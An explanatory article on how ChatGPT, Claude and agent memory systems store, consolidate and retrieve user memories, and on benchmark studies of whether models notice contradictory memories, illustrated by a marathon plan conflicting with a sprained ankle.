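ChatGPT may not always load the whole list. OpenAI now mentions automatic prioritization of saved memories on some plans. A reply in the forum thread *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?* reports that the company's FAQ named recency and how often the user discusses a topic as factors in which memories stay "top of mind". If a user talks about marathon training twice a week and mentioned the ankle once, ChatGPT could then keep M1 in context and drop M3. This would resemble the feedback loop in which each retrieval makes a memory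 count as recent again.

### What 65 real users had in their lists

Nobody seems to have counted contradictions in real ChatGPT memories, but Dash and colleagues provide the best evidence of what those memories contain. They recruited 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested their ChatGPT data under European privacy law and donated it. The researchers searched the data for every time ChatGPT updated its saved memories and found 2,050 entries, from 65 of the 80 users.

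That is about 32 entries per user. At 20 tokens each, they would take 640 tokens, or 0.3% of a 200,000-token context. A developer has little reason to search a list that short. The average list at any one time was probably a bit shorter, because the count covers entries made over the whole history and users can delete them.

Thirty-two memories make only 496 pairs, so all of them could feasibly be checked for contradictions. Dash and colleagues didn't do this because they were studying whether each memory matched what the user had said. They had GPT-4o grade the entries against the user's chats and earlier memories, and it rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." Entries like this could contradict true ones even though the user never changed their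 mind.

The researchers also found that users hadn't explicitly asked to save anything for 96% of entries. They detected requests by looking for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some that users phrased differently. Even so, most users probably didn't know exactly what was in their list, and they wouldn't have corrected entries they didn't know about.

GPT-4o found a desire in 781 of the entries (38%) and an intention in 168. Plans and wishes often lapse without the person saying so. Only about 92 entries contained health information, although 35% of users had at least one. A typical list would therefore contain many goals and few of the facts about injury or illness that might rule them out. Some users probably had a pair like M1 and M3, but this is an inference from the totals.

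### A summary of past chats

In April 2025, ChatGPT began to use past chats that weren't in the saved list. Johann Rehberger, who investigated the feature, found signs that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary and inserted it into every new chat. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, had at first assumed that ChatGPT searched the past chats.

Willison got ChatGPT to print what looked like this summary. It had sections on the user's preferences for replies, topics of past conversations and facts about the user, as well as technical details such as the type of phone. A model can make up a description of its own instructions, but this one included the age of Willison's account in weeks and the exact version of the app, which a model seems unlikely to invent.

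Willison uploaded a photo of a dog and asked ChatGPT to put the dog in a pelican costume. The resulting image had a large sign in the background reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where Willison lives. Top-k search would be unlikely to retrieve a statement about someone's home town for a request about a dog's costume, because the two are not similar. The sign is easier to explain if the town was already in the context.

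Entries in the summary had dates. Half Moon Bay, for instance, came up between June and October 2024. These dates would help a model decide between two home cities if the summary mentioned both.

OpenAI has since confirmed part of this account. It describes the 2025 feature as the first version of "dreaming", a background process that reads past chats and curates memories from them. OpenAI considers its June 2026 successor, Dreaming V3, the first version good enough to work without the saved list. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile with sections on subjects such as work, hobbies and travel.

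The company hasn't specified how much of this profile enters each chat. According to its help page, the high-level summary that users can see may omit details that ChatGPT can still use, and ChatGPT searches a user's history only when relevant context is likely to improve its response.

A conflict could now reach the model in several ways. Both memories might be in the profile, a search might find both, or the profile might supply the memory about the marathon while a search finds the one about the ankle. The last two depend on ChatGPT running a search. A request for a running plan might well prompt it to look up the user's training, but it is less clear whether it would look for injuries.

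#### OpenAI's test results

OpenAI tested the three generations of memory on recalling facts, following preferences and staying current as time passes. The Decoder reports these scores:

- Recall rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026.
- The score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%.
- The score for staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026.

The last score is the most relevant here because it covers prompts whose right answer changes over time. The new system still got about a quarter of them wrong. In OpenAI's example, the old memory causes ChatGPT to recommend takeaways in Singapore after the user has flown home. The new process changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

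That is an easier problem than the sprained ankle. The software can check the calendar to see whether a July trip has ended, but nothing in "the user is training for a marathon" indicates that it stops being true in June. None of the three tests measures contradictory memories separately, so the scores don't show how well dreaming handles the example in OpenAI's FAQ.

### How a rewrite can settle a conflict or hide it

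Consolidation can reconsider many chats at once, unlike the checks that some systems make when they save a single memory. If the process reads the March chat about the marathon together with the June chat about the ankle, it could write any of the following:

| New summary | Effect on the conflict |
|---|---|
| The user was training for an October marathon but badly sprained an ankle in June. Ask before planning any runs. | Settled, and both facts survive |
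| The user is recovering from a badly sprained ankle. | Safe for now, but the assistant can't ask about the race |
| The user is a keen runner who is training for an October marathon. | Hidden, and the assistant plans a two-hour run |

The first version makes co-retrieval unnecessary, as Opus's updated notes did in MEME. The third is worse than an ordinary retrieval failure. When top-k search misses the ankle memory, a differently worded question may find it later. If the summary omits the ankle, ChatGPT can recall it only by searching the old chats, and nothing in the summary indicates that there is anything to search for.

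Small losses add up when a summary is rewritten repeatedly. Suppose a nightly process works only from the previous summary and has a 1% chance each night of dropping the mention of the ankle. After 90 nights, the chance that the summary still mentions it is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40%. A process that goes back to the original chats could restore it. OpenAI's process does use chat history, but the company hasn't explained how it chooses which chats to read together. If it reads March's chats in one batch and June's in another, it could separate the marathon from the ankle, just as retrieval can.

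Users can also play down one side of a conflict themselves by choosing "Don't mention this again" in ChatGPT's memory summary. This makes ChatGPT less likely to refer to a fact but leaves the original chat in place. A user who is tired of hearing about their ankle might choose this option, and ChatGPT might then leave the ankle out of its next running plan.

Some people relied on the exact wording of the old list. One user in the forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* had treated the list as "a lightweight configuration layer" and found the change very disruptive. Loosely paraphrasing "the user likes Thai food" does little harm, but an instruction may depend on its wording. OpenAI lets some users switch back to the list, which has a version history on some plans.

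### Claude saves topics, but not health by default

Claude's older memory worked much like ChatGPT's 2025 summary. Every 24 hours, it combined the user's chats into a new summary, which it added to every new chat outside a project. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, only a few organisations still have this version.

Other users have a memory system that Anthropic introduced on 25 August 2026, going by the date of Android Authority's *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat* (2026). Claude now saves individual topics during a chat instead of waiting for it to end. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* describes these topics as a list of files that the user can read and edit. If a deadline moves, the next chat should already have the new date. Anthropic doesn't specify whether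 Claude loads every topic into each chat or selects some of them. If it loads every topic, retrieval can't keep two conflicting ones apart.

Users on paid plans can also ask Claude to search past chats. This is retrieval in the ordinary sense, and each search appears in the chat as a tool call. In Anthropic's examples, the user prompts the search with a question such as "What did we discuss about [topic]?", which a user who has forgotten about the ankle won't ask.

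A privacy rule may affect this example more than any search method. By default, Claude does not save sensitive topics, which include health, so it could save that the user is training for a marathon but not that the user has sprained an ankle. For users who keep the default, P(S) would then be zero for any conflict between an injury and a plan. Claude shows a notice the first time it declines to save something for this reason. The user can turn on saving for sensitive topics, but Claude won't go back and save what it skipped. The chat about the ankle stays in the history, where a search could find it.

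The rule is reasonable, since many people don't want software to store information about their health. ChatGPT's saved list made it easier to connect the ankle with the marathon partly because it contained more than it was supposed to. Dash and colleagues note that OpenAI's policy was not to remember sensitive information unless the user asked, but they found saved health information for about a third of users.

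### Walls between projects

Both products let users group chats into projects, where the software deliberately separates memories. In ChatGPT, chats in a project with project-only memory can refer to each other but not to chats outside the project, and outside chats can't refer to them. If the user plans the marathon in such a project and mentions the ankle in an ordinary chat, the Sunday running plan will never take the ankle into account, however the user words the request.

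By default, Claude shares memory more widely. In a project, it uses that project's memory and the user's general memory, and in ordinary chats it can use what it saved in projects. But it can't use one project's memory in another. Suppose the user has one project for the marathon and another for physiotherapy exercises, and has allowed Claude to store health topics.

| Where the chat takes place | General memory | Marathon project's memory | Physiotherapy project's memory |
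|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Available | Available | Available |
| Marathon project | Available | Available | Not available |
| Physiotherapy project | Available | Not available | Available |

Only an ordinary chat could bring the two together, and users can prevent this by turning off a setting called "Use account memory".

This is much closer to Lewis's fragments than top-k retrieval is, because the compartments are real, overlap in the general memory, and keep the same boundaries when the user rewords a question. It is also the clearest case of a deployed assistant keeping contradictory commitments apart week after week, as the separation hypothesis requires.

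Users may have good reasons to want different instructions in different projects. Before OpenAI offered project-only memory, Willison had asked for something like it so that he could learn woodworking from an assistant pretending to be a pangolin without the pangolin turning up in other chats. "Talk like a pangolin" and "be brief and professional" are each right in their own project, though they look contradictory in a single list.

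ChatGPT can also separate memory in one direction. A locked chat can still draw on ordinary memory, but what the user writes there doesn't affect other chats. If the user mentioned an injury in a locked chat, only that chat could draw on it, while every chat could still draw on the marathon.

### Agents that keep their memory in files

Agents that do long tasks often store memories as text files. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, which developers can add to their own agents, lets Claude create, read, edit and delete files in a folder. The agent opens files when it needs them, because loading everything at once could take up too much of the context.

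*How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025) explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads instructions from the current folder and the folders above it at the start of a session. It loads a subfolder's instructions only when it reads a file there. If the current folder's instructions contradict a subfolder's, both are in context once Claude reads a file in the subfolder. A contradiction between two subfolders' instructions can go unnoticed until Claude reads files from both in one session.

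Claude Code also writes its own notes. According to Transformer Math's *Memory System*, it always loads an index file, MEMORY.md, with a one-line pointer to each of the other memory files. *How Claude Code Actually Remembers Things* adds that Claude Code uses no embeddings and that files more than a day old carry a warning about their age. *Memory Hierarchy*, based on the source code, lists a component that selects relevant memories. These are outsiders' accounts, and Anthropic may have changed the design since.

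An index could help with the ankle. Suppose it contains these two lines:

- `running.md`: October marathon plan
- `health.md`: sprained ankle, June

A model about to write a running plan would have both lines in its context, so it wouldn't need embedding similarity to connect them. But if the second line reads only "health notes", the model would have to infer that the file is worth opening, so whether the two memories stay apart would depend on how well the model described the file in an earlier session.

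#### The Pokémon Red comparison

An index works best when it has few files to cover. *The components of agent memory* (Anthropic, 2026) compares Claude models that played the video game *Pokémon Red* while keeping their own notes. According to *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), Claude Sonnet 3.7 recorded battles, items and characters indiscriminately. After 10,000 steps, it had 413 files, many out of date, and had won one of the game's badges. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files of strategies, plans and rules that it had checked, and won four badges. *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (Illingworth, 2026) gives the same figures.

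Fable 5 is a far stronger model than Sonnet 3.7 and would probably have won more badges with any set of notes, so this doesn't show that having fewer files causes better play. But the number of files affects how easy conflicts are to notice. Nine files make 36 pairs, and a model can read all nine. With 413 files there are 85,078 pairs, and Sonnet 3.7 was already spending much of its effort on searching.

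Another episode from the same experiments fits the separation hypothesis better. Claude wrote down the wrong location for a building, relied on the note, and kept falling into the same trap. The log of its earlier play contradicted the note, but Claude didn't correct it while playing. A separate "dreaming" pass later compared the two and rewrote the note, after which Claude got through that part of the game.

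Anthropic's researchers also tested dreaming on 350,000 company documents, from which the model built a wiki of linked articles. Answers based on search alone met 53% of the marking criteria, and those based on both the wiki and search met 61%. The test had only 25 questions, according to the Korean summary *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), so the gap could easily be due to chance. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that a consolidated account works better alongside search than as a replacement for it.

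The experiments also support keeping automatically loaded memory short. 杨 reports that too much of it uses up tokens and makes the model worse at following instructions. This is the main argument against solving the problem by loading everything, but it is much weaker for a list of 32 short facts than for a large folder of notes.

Dreaming could correct the note about the building only because the log still existed. Products differ in whether such records remain available. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an audit log of every change to an agent's memory, and developers can undo changes. In the Claude app, deleting a chat doesn't delete the memories Claude saved from it, so if one of those memories is wrong, no later process can check it against the original conversation.

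Claude Code may get a similar process. *What We Learned from the Claude Code Leak* describes a disabled feature called AutoDream, which goes over memory files when the user is idle. Under its instructions, the model should avoid contradictions when combining new information with old, and remove outdated memories.

No such process can find a conflict if one side was never written down. Illingworth had told an AI research tool, in a line near the top of its memory file, to collect only peer-reviewed work. The most useful material in the field then began to appear as preprints and company reports, but no one recorded this change in the file. The tool kept leaving out such material for months, and Illingworth found out only after colleagues kept sending papers that it should have caught.

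## Whether models notice a conflict once both facts have been read

A model may not notice a conflict even when both facts are in its context. In STALE and MEME, models given both facts often still gave outdated answers. But those benchmarks mainly graded answers, and a model can answer wrongly after noticing a conflict or correctly without noticing it.

Studies from 2026 that measure more directly whether models notice conflicts report scores from 7% to 93%. Recent models reading openly contradictory statements score highest. Scores are lowest when the user only implies the conflict, and for memory systems that may have lost one of the statements before the model could compare them.

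### 73 conflicts planted in legal documents

The closest thing to a controlled test of separation comes from document review, not personal memory. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 11 due-diligence tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work for AI agents. In each task, agents read a collection of documents and write a report on any red flags. The researchers planted 73 conflicts, five to seven per task, by changing recurring figures in some places but not others. They gave the agents only the ordinary instructions.

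They compared three arrangements:

- **Single agent.** One agent reads the documents and writes the report.
- **Optional delegation.** A lead agent can read the documents itself and can also create workers, which have their own contexts and send back their findings.
- **Compulsory delegation.** Each worker reads its own share of the documents. The lead can't open them and relies on what the workers send.

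GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each did every task twice under each arrangement, which gave 438 chances per arrangement to detect a conflict. Spending was about the same for all three. A conflict counted as detected if the report flagged the discrepancy and described the numbers accurately.

| | Single agent | Optional delegation | Compulsory delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both figures | 220 (50.2%) | 275 (62.8%) | 301 (68.7%) |
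| Both figures reached the lead or only agent | 220 (50.2%) | 240 (54.8%) | 107 (24.4%) |
| The report flagged the conflict | 71 (16.2%) | 106 (24.2%) | 58 (13.2%) |

When delegation was compulsory, the system found the most pairs of conflicting figures but flagged the fewest. Together, the workers covered more of the documents, but the two figures in a pair often ended up in different workers' contexts.

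#### One worker or two

The researchers looked at how a single agent had done on the 301 conflicting pairs that the workers found when delegation was compulsory.

| Who read the two figures | Pairs | Flagged under compulsory delegation | Flagged by a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same worker | 111 | 34.2% | 22.5% |
| Different workers | 190 | 10.0% | 18.9% |

Delegation did better than a single agent when one worker happened to read both figures, possibly because each worker had less to read. When different workers read them, the workers flagged about half as many conflicts as the single agent did, which is consistent with separation preventing agents from noticing conflicts. An assistant would face a similar problem if its user kept the marathon in one project and the physiotherapy in another, each with its own memory.

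Most of the loss happened when workers reported back. A worker that has read a revenue figure in one contract has little reason to mention it if it hasn't seen the different figure in another. When different workers had read the two figures, their reports left out at least one of them 73.2% of the time. But a worker that had read both still left out at least one 50.5% of the time, so splitting up the documents explains only part of the loss.

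The lead sometimes failed to flag a conflict even when the workers' reports included both figures. When one worker supplied both, the lead flagged the conflict in 52 of 72 cases (72.2%). That rate is probably high because a worker that reports both figures has often already noticed the mismatch. When the figures came from different workers, the lead had to compare them itself, and it flagged only 6 of 35 conflicts (17.1%).

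#### What the single agents missed

Separation between agents can't explain the single agent's results either. It read both figures for 220 conflicts and flagged 71, so it noticed at most about a third of the conflicts it could have noticed. The models differed a great deal:

| Single agent | Read both figures | Flagged the conflict | Flagged, as a share of pairs read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 102 of 146 | 23 | 23% |
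| GPT-6 Luna | 87 of 146 | 25 | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 31 of 146 | 23 | 74% |

The GPT models read both facts in about three times as many conflicting pairs as Haiku did, but flagged almost exactly the same number. Haiku may have opened only the most prominent documents, where a mismatch is easier to spot, so its higher flagging rate doesn't show that it is better at noticing conflicts.

The study also counted a figure as read if it ever appeared in the output of a search or a document tool. An agent working through a large collection may have lost or compressed the first figure by the time it reached the second. Some of these misses could therefore have happened because the same agent read the two figures too far apart in time.

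#### Why optional delegation did best

Optional delegation had the highest detection rate for all three models, but in the GPT models' runs the leads did nearly all the useful reading themselves. The GPT models created workers in only 19 of their 44 runs, and each model's workers reported both figures for only one of 146 conflicts.

Haiku created workers in every run. With workers, its lead agent received both figures for 55 conflicts and flagged 44 of them (80%). Working alone, Haiku read both figures for 31 conflicts and flagged 23 (74%). The rates were similar. Because Haiku usually noticed a conflict once it had both figures, bringing more pairs into one context led it to flag more conflicts.

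Zhang and colleagues list several limits. The conflicts were all numerical and came from only 11 tasks, and each model was run only twice. Compulsory delegation also changed three things at once, since it forced the lead to use workers, divided up the documents and barred the lead from reading them. The researchers didn't choose which worker would read which figure, so the pairs split between workers may have been harder to begin with, which would fit the single agent's slightly lower score on them. A cleaner experiment would supply the same evidence each time and vary only which agents receive it.

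The workers also received assigned documents instead of searching by similarity. The experiment is therefore evidence about the effects of separating two facts, but not about how often a memory system would separate them.

### Right answers without recognition

MemConflict uses a setting closer to an assistant's memory. Tao and colleagues tested six memory systems on 12 simulated users' histories, which averaged 52 sessions and about 204,000 tokens. In part of the test, a user states a fact that can't change, such as a birthplace, then contradicts it with a false statement 10 to 45 sessions later. The system has to give the true value. Further questions check whether it recognises that the history contains contradictory statements.

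| System | Gave the true value | Recognised the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 26.4% | 25.0% |
| MemOS | 43.8% | 23.6% |
| LangMem | 19.4% | 20.8% |
| Letta | 22.2% | 20.3% |
| Mem0 | 19.4% | 15.3% |
| Memobase | 41.7% | 6.9% |

Memobase gave the true value about six times as often as it recognised a contradiction. The simplest way this could happen is that the search returns only one of the two statements. If it returns the true birthplace but not the false one, the model answers correctly and has nothing to compare it with.

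If a system retrieves only the true statement, a benchmark that grades only answers would still count the conflict as resolved. A slightly reworded query might retrieve only the false one. A high accuracy score is therefore compatible with the hypothesis that retrieval keeps conflicting memories apart.

A low recognition score combines failures of storage, retrieval and noticing, so it is closer to the overall chance that a system confronts a conflict than to the chance that it notices one already in context. The score may also overstate how well the system does in ordinary use, since users rarely ask their assistant whether they have contradicted themselves.

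#### Retrieving more, and from further back

Tao and colleagues varied the number of memories retrieved and checked whether the correct one was among them, but not whether a model noticed the conflict. Averaged over three kinds of conflict, Letta found the correct memory for 52.4% of questions when it retrieved two memories and 72.5% when it retrieved five, while Memobase hardly improved. For preferences that depend on circumstances, Memobase's rate was identical at two, three and five memories, which suggests that it had never stored those preferences in a usable form.

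All six systems also retrieved the correct memory less often, and answered less accurately, when 20 to 25 sessions separated the two statements than when 5 to 10 did. Cosine similarity ignores dates, so the effect presumably comes from something else, such as how a system updates its memories over successive sessions. Real contradictions may be much further apart. The runner's statements about the marathon and the ankle are three months apart, and a daily user could have ninety or more sessions in that time.

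Retrieving the correct memory didn't always lead to the correct answer. When a user's circumstances had really changed, LangMem had the current fact among its top three memories for 78.4% of questions but answered only 49.7% correctly. So for at least 28.7% of questions, it retrieved the right memory and still answered wrongly. LangMem was unusual in this, since a missing memory was the more common cause of error for most systems and kinds of conflict.

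### Open contradictions: how scores on BEAM rose

*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduced BEAM, a benchmark of 100 artificial conversations that run from about 100,000 to 10 million tokens. One of the ten abilities it tests is contradiction resolution, which means detecting and reconciling inconsistent statements made far apart. Annotators broke each ideal answer into small points, and a language model grades responses by giving no credit, half credit or full credit for each point.

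In a 2025 study, no method tested scored above 5.3% on contradictions at any conversation length. Retrieval wasn't the main obstacle, because models such as GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash did just as badly with the whole conversation in their context. The researchers called contradiction detection a challenging open problem.

Scores have since risen greatly. *Eywa*, *Context as an Environment*, *Fortunate Recall* and Yadav's *MemStrata* each present a new memory system and report its results on BEAM.

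*Eywa* (2026) reports the highest score, with its system averaging 93.2% on 70 questions and answering 52 of them perfectly. For the 10-million-token conversations, *Context as an Environment* (2026) reports 88.1% for its system, Scroll, alongside the published scores of three other systems. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) counts the questions each system passed, and Yadav (2026), in *MemStrata*, compares a commercial product with plain embedding search.

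| Source | System | Result on contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| *Eywa* | Eywa | 93.2% |
| *Context as an Environment* | Scroll | 88.1% |
| *Context as an Environment* | Exabase M-1 | 58.8% |
| *Context as an Environment* | Hindsight | 56.9% |
| *Context as an Environment* | Mem0 | 32.5% |
| Yadav | MemStrata | 78.8% |
| Yadav | Embedding search | 74.2% |
| *Fortunate Recall* | Fortunate Recall | 29 of 70 passed |
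| *Fortunate Recall* | The same system without memory types | 19 of 70 passed |
| *Fortunate Recall* | Mem0 | 5 of 70 passed |

We can't rank these systems across papers. Mem0 scores 32.5% in one and passes 7% of the questions in another, because the papers use different models, conversation lengths and scoring rules. Scores also depend on the judge. In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026), one system passed 69.3% of BEAM questions across all question types with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 84.1% with GPT-6 Sol.

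The most useful comparison is probably with embedding search, which scored about 3% on million-token conversations in 2025. In Yadav's test, it scored 74.2% on conversations of the same length, with a much newer model, Qwen 3.8 27B, reading the results. MemStrata beat it by little more than one question out of 30. Plain embedding search has no special memory design, so that can't explain any of the rise since 2025, though differences in grading and in the amount of text retrieved may explain some of it.

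Memory design can still help. The system in *Fortunate Recall* sorts memories into types, each with its own rules for how memories age, and it passed ten more questions with the types than without them.

BEAM's contradictions are relatively easy to retrieve and to notice because the two statements in each are about the same thing. M1 and M2, the marathon and the decision to give up running, are a fairly similar case. A good current model that reads both would probably notice the conflict.

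### Conflicts that the user only implies

Models do much worse when nobody states the contradiction. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) tested 16 models on dialogues followed by a new message that implicitly conflicted with what came before. On average, they handled the conflict correctly in 19.8% of their replies. The earlier dialogue was in the context, so retrieval could not have separated the conflicting information.

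A model might detect a conflict but leave it out of its reply out of politeness. A second test helps to check this, because the models had to label each message as an implicit conflict, an explicit revision or normal dialogue. On average they identified only 25.0% of the implicit conflicts, and the best model identified 53.3%. The models often labelled the rest as normal dialogue. Politeness is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that replies don't mention conflicts.

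#### Preferences that change after a life event

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests a subtler kind of change. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks, but never says so. When the user later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model must choose among five replies, one of which suits the old preference. The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations.

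The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. These scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five other models got wrong without the history. But when a preference had changed, all 25 models picked the outdated one more often than they would have if their wrong answers had been spread evenly.

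Two further tests help to locate the problem:

- Two of the newest models did no better with only the relevant conversations than with the full history of about 163,000 tokens.
- Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points.

So these models could use a change of preference when someone stated it explicitly, but they often failed to infer it from the event. Replacing the full history with passages chosen by keyword search, embedding search or recency lowered every model's accuracy.

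The models' answers may not have been unreasonable. Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked about their preferences before and after events the participants had planned. Only 17.5% of the events led to large changes in several related preferences. News of a promotion is therefore fairly weak evidence that someone's taste in conversation has changed, and an assistant that sticks with the stated preference will often be right. Some of the simulated histories contain later hints of the new preference, which makes the errors harder to excuse. Still, in real use the best response would often be to ask whether the preference has changed, which a multiple-choice test doesn't allow.

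The sprained ankle is a much stronger clue than a promotion because it rules out a two-hour run this Sunday, whatever the user prefers. A model with both facts in its context should notice the connection.

### Noticing a conflict without acting on it

Some conflicts have no right answer until the user supplies more information. Yang and colleagues built TANGLE, a benchmark of 541 such cases. In one, a user wants to know which documents to gather for an insurance claim, but the written policy and an unverified verbal exception differ on how to file it. Other cases involve preferences that depend on an unstated context, or habits that the user keeps dropping and resuming.

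The researchers ran each case in two ways. In one, five models received all the relevant memories plus six distracting ones on similar subjects. In the other, a memory system first had to extract the memories from dozens of chats. Two language models graded each response from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including whether it recognised the conflict and whether it asked a useful question about it.

With all the evidence in context, the models were fairly good at recognising conflicts. These are the average scores from the two judges on a balanced sample of 60 cases:

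| | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the conflict | 3.27 | 3.02 |
| Explained why it existed | 2.73 | 2.27 |
| Matched confidence to the evidence | 2.02 | 2.05 |
| Asked a useful question about it | 1.54 | 1.69 |

The models often described the conflict and then gave advice as if it had been resolved. The gap between description and advice was widest for unstable habits. A model would accurately recount how a user had started and abandoned a routine several times, then recommend the current version with little sign of doubt. In the runner's case, this would mean mentioning both the marathon and the ankle, then writing the plan anyway.

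Distracting memories barely affected how well models recognised conflicts. Increasing their number from zero to six lowered the recognition score by only 0.09 or 0.15 points, depending on the judge. This is mildly encouraging for developers who want to retrieve more memories, although six is a small number.

#### What the memory systems left out

The results looked different when models depended on a memory system. Yang and colleagues checked how often the retrieved memories still contained the whole conflict:

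| Memory system | Complete conflict available to the model |
|---|---|
| Letta | 91.7% |
| Mem0 | 69.1% |
| A-mem | 47.0% |
| MemOS | 46.2% |

When models had the complete conflict, they recognised it about equally well whichever system had supplied it. When part of it was missing, recognition scores fell for every system. The main limit in these cases was what the system extracted and retrieved. A low score may mean that retrieval separated two stored statements, but it may also mean that the system failed to save one of them or lost the date or source that explained the disagreement.

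MemOS came last on TANGLE but had the best average accuracy on MemConflict. Each MemConflict question has one valid value, so a system can do well by keeping that value and losing the one that conflicts with it, whereas TANGLE requires both values. A memory system that prunes its store aggressively could therefore improve on MemConflict while making it impossible for the model to notice conflicts in TANGLE.

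A simple automatic check is unlikely to solve the problem, since a program that looked for opposing words in the memories found only 18.1% of the conflicts. A more promising method was to have the model decide, before writing anything, whether to commit to an answer, give conditional advice, ask, verify, defer or suggest a trial that the user could easily reverse. With this step, all three models tested gave advice that better matched the evidence.

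### How many misses would a shared context fix?

In the document-review experiment, workers under compulsory delegation found both figures for 301 conflicts, and the reports flagged 57 of these. When one worker had read both figures, the detection rate was 34.2%. If one worker had read both figures every time and that rate had held, a rough estimate is that the reports would have flagged about 103.

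| The 301 conflicts that workers found | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged in the experiment | 57 |
| Missed, but flagged if one worker had read both figures | About 46 |
| Missed either way | About 198 |

On this estimate, separation between workers caused about a fifth of the misses. The true share may be lower if the split pairs were already harder to detect. It would be higher for a model like Haiku, which flagged most of the pairs it read on its own.

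The balance should differ for the runner's memories. M1 and M2 contradict each other fairly openly, so a capable model will probably notice the conflict if it receives both. A failure would more likely mean that the system had lost or left out one of them. With M1 and M3, the search may miss the memory about the ankle, and a model that reads it may still not connect it with the running plan.

Models in *HorizonBench* did better when a sentence stated what had changed, which suggests a way to deal with the second obstacle. A memory of the ankle that ends "Ask before planning any runs" would also state its connection to running, like the best of the rewritten summaries described earlier. The system would still have to retrieve that memory, but the word "runs" should bring it closer to the Sunday query.
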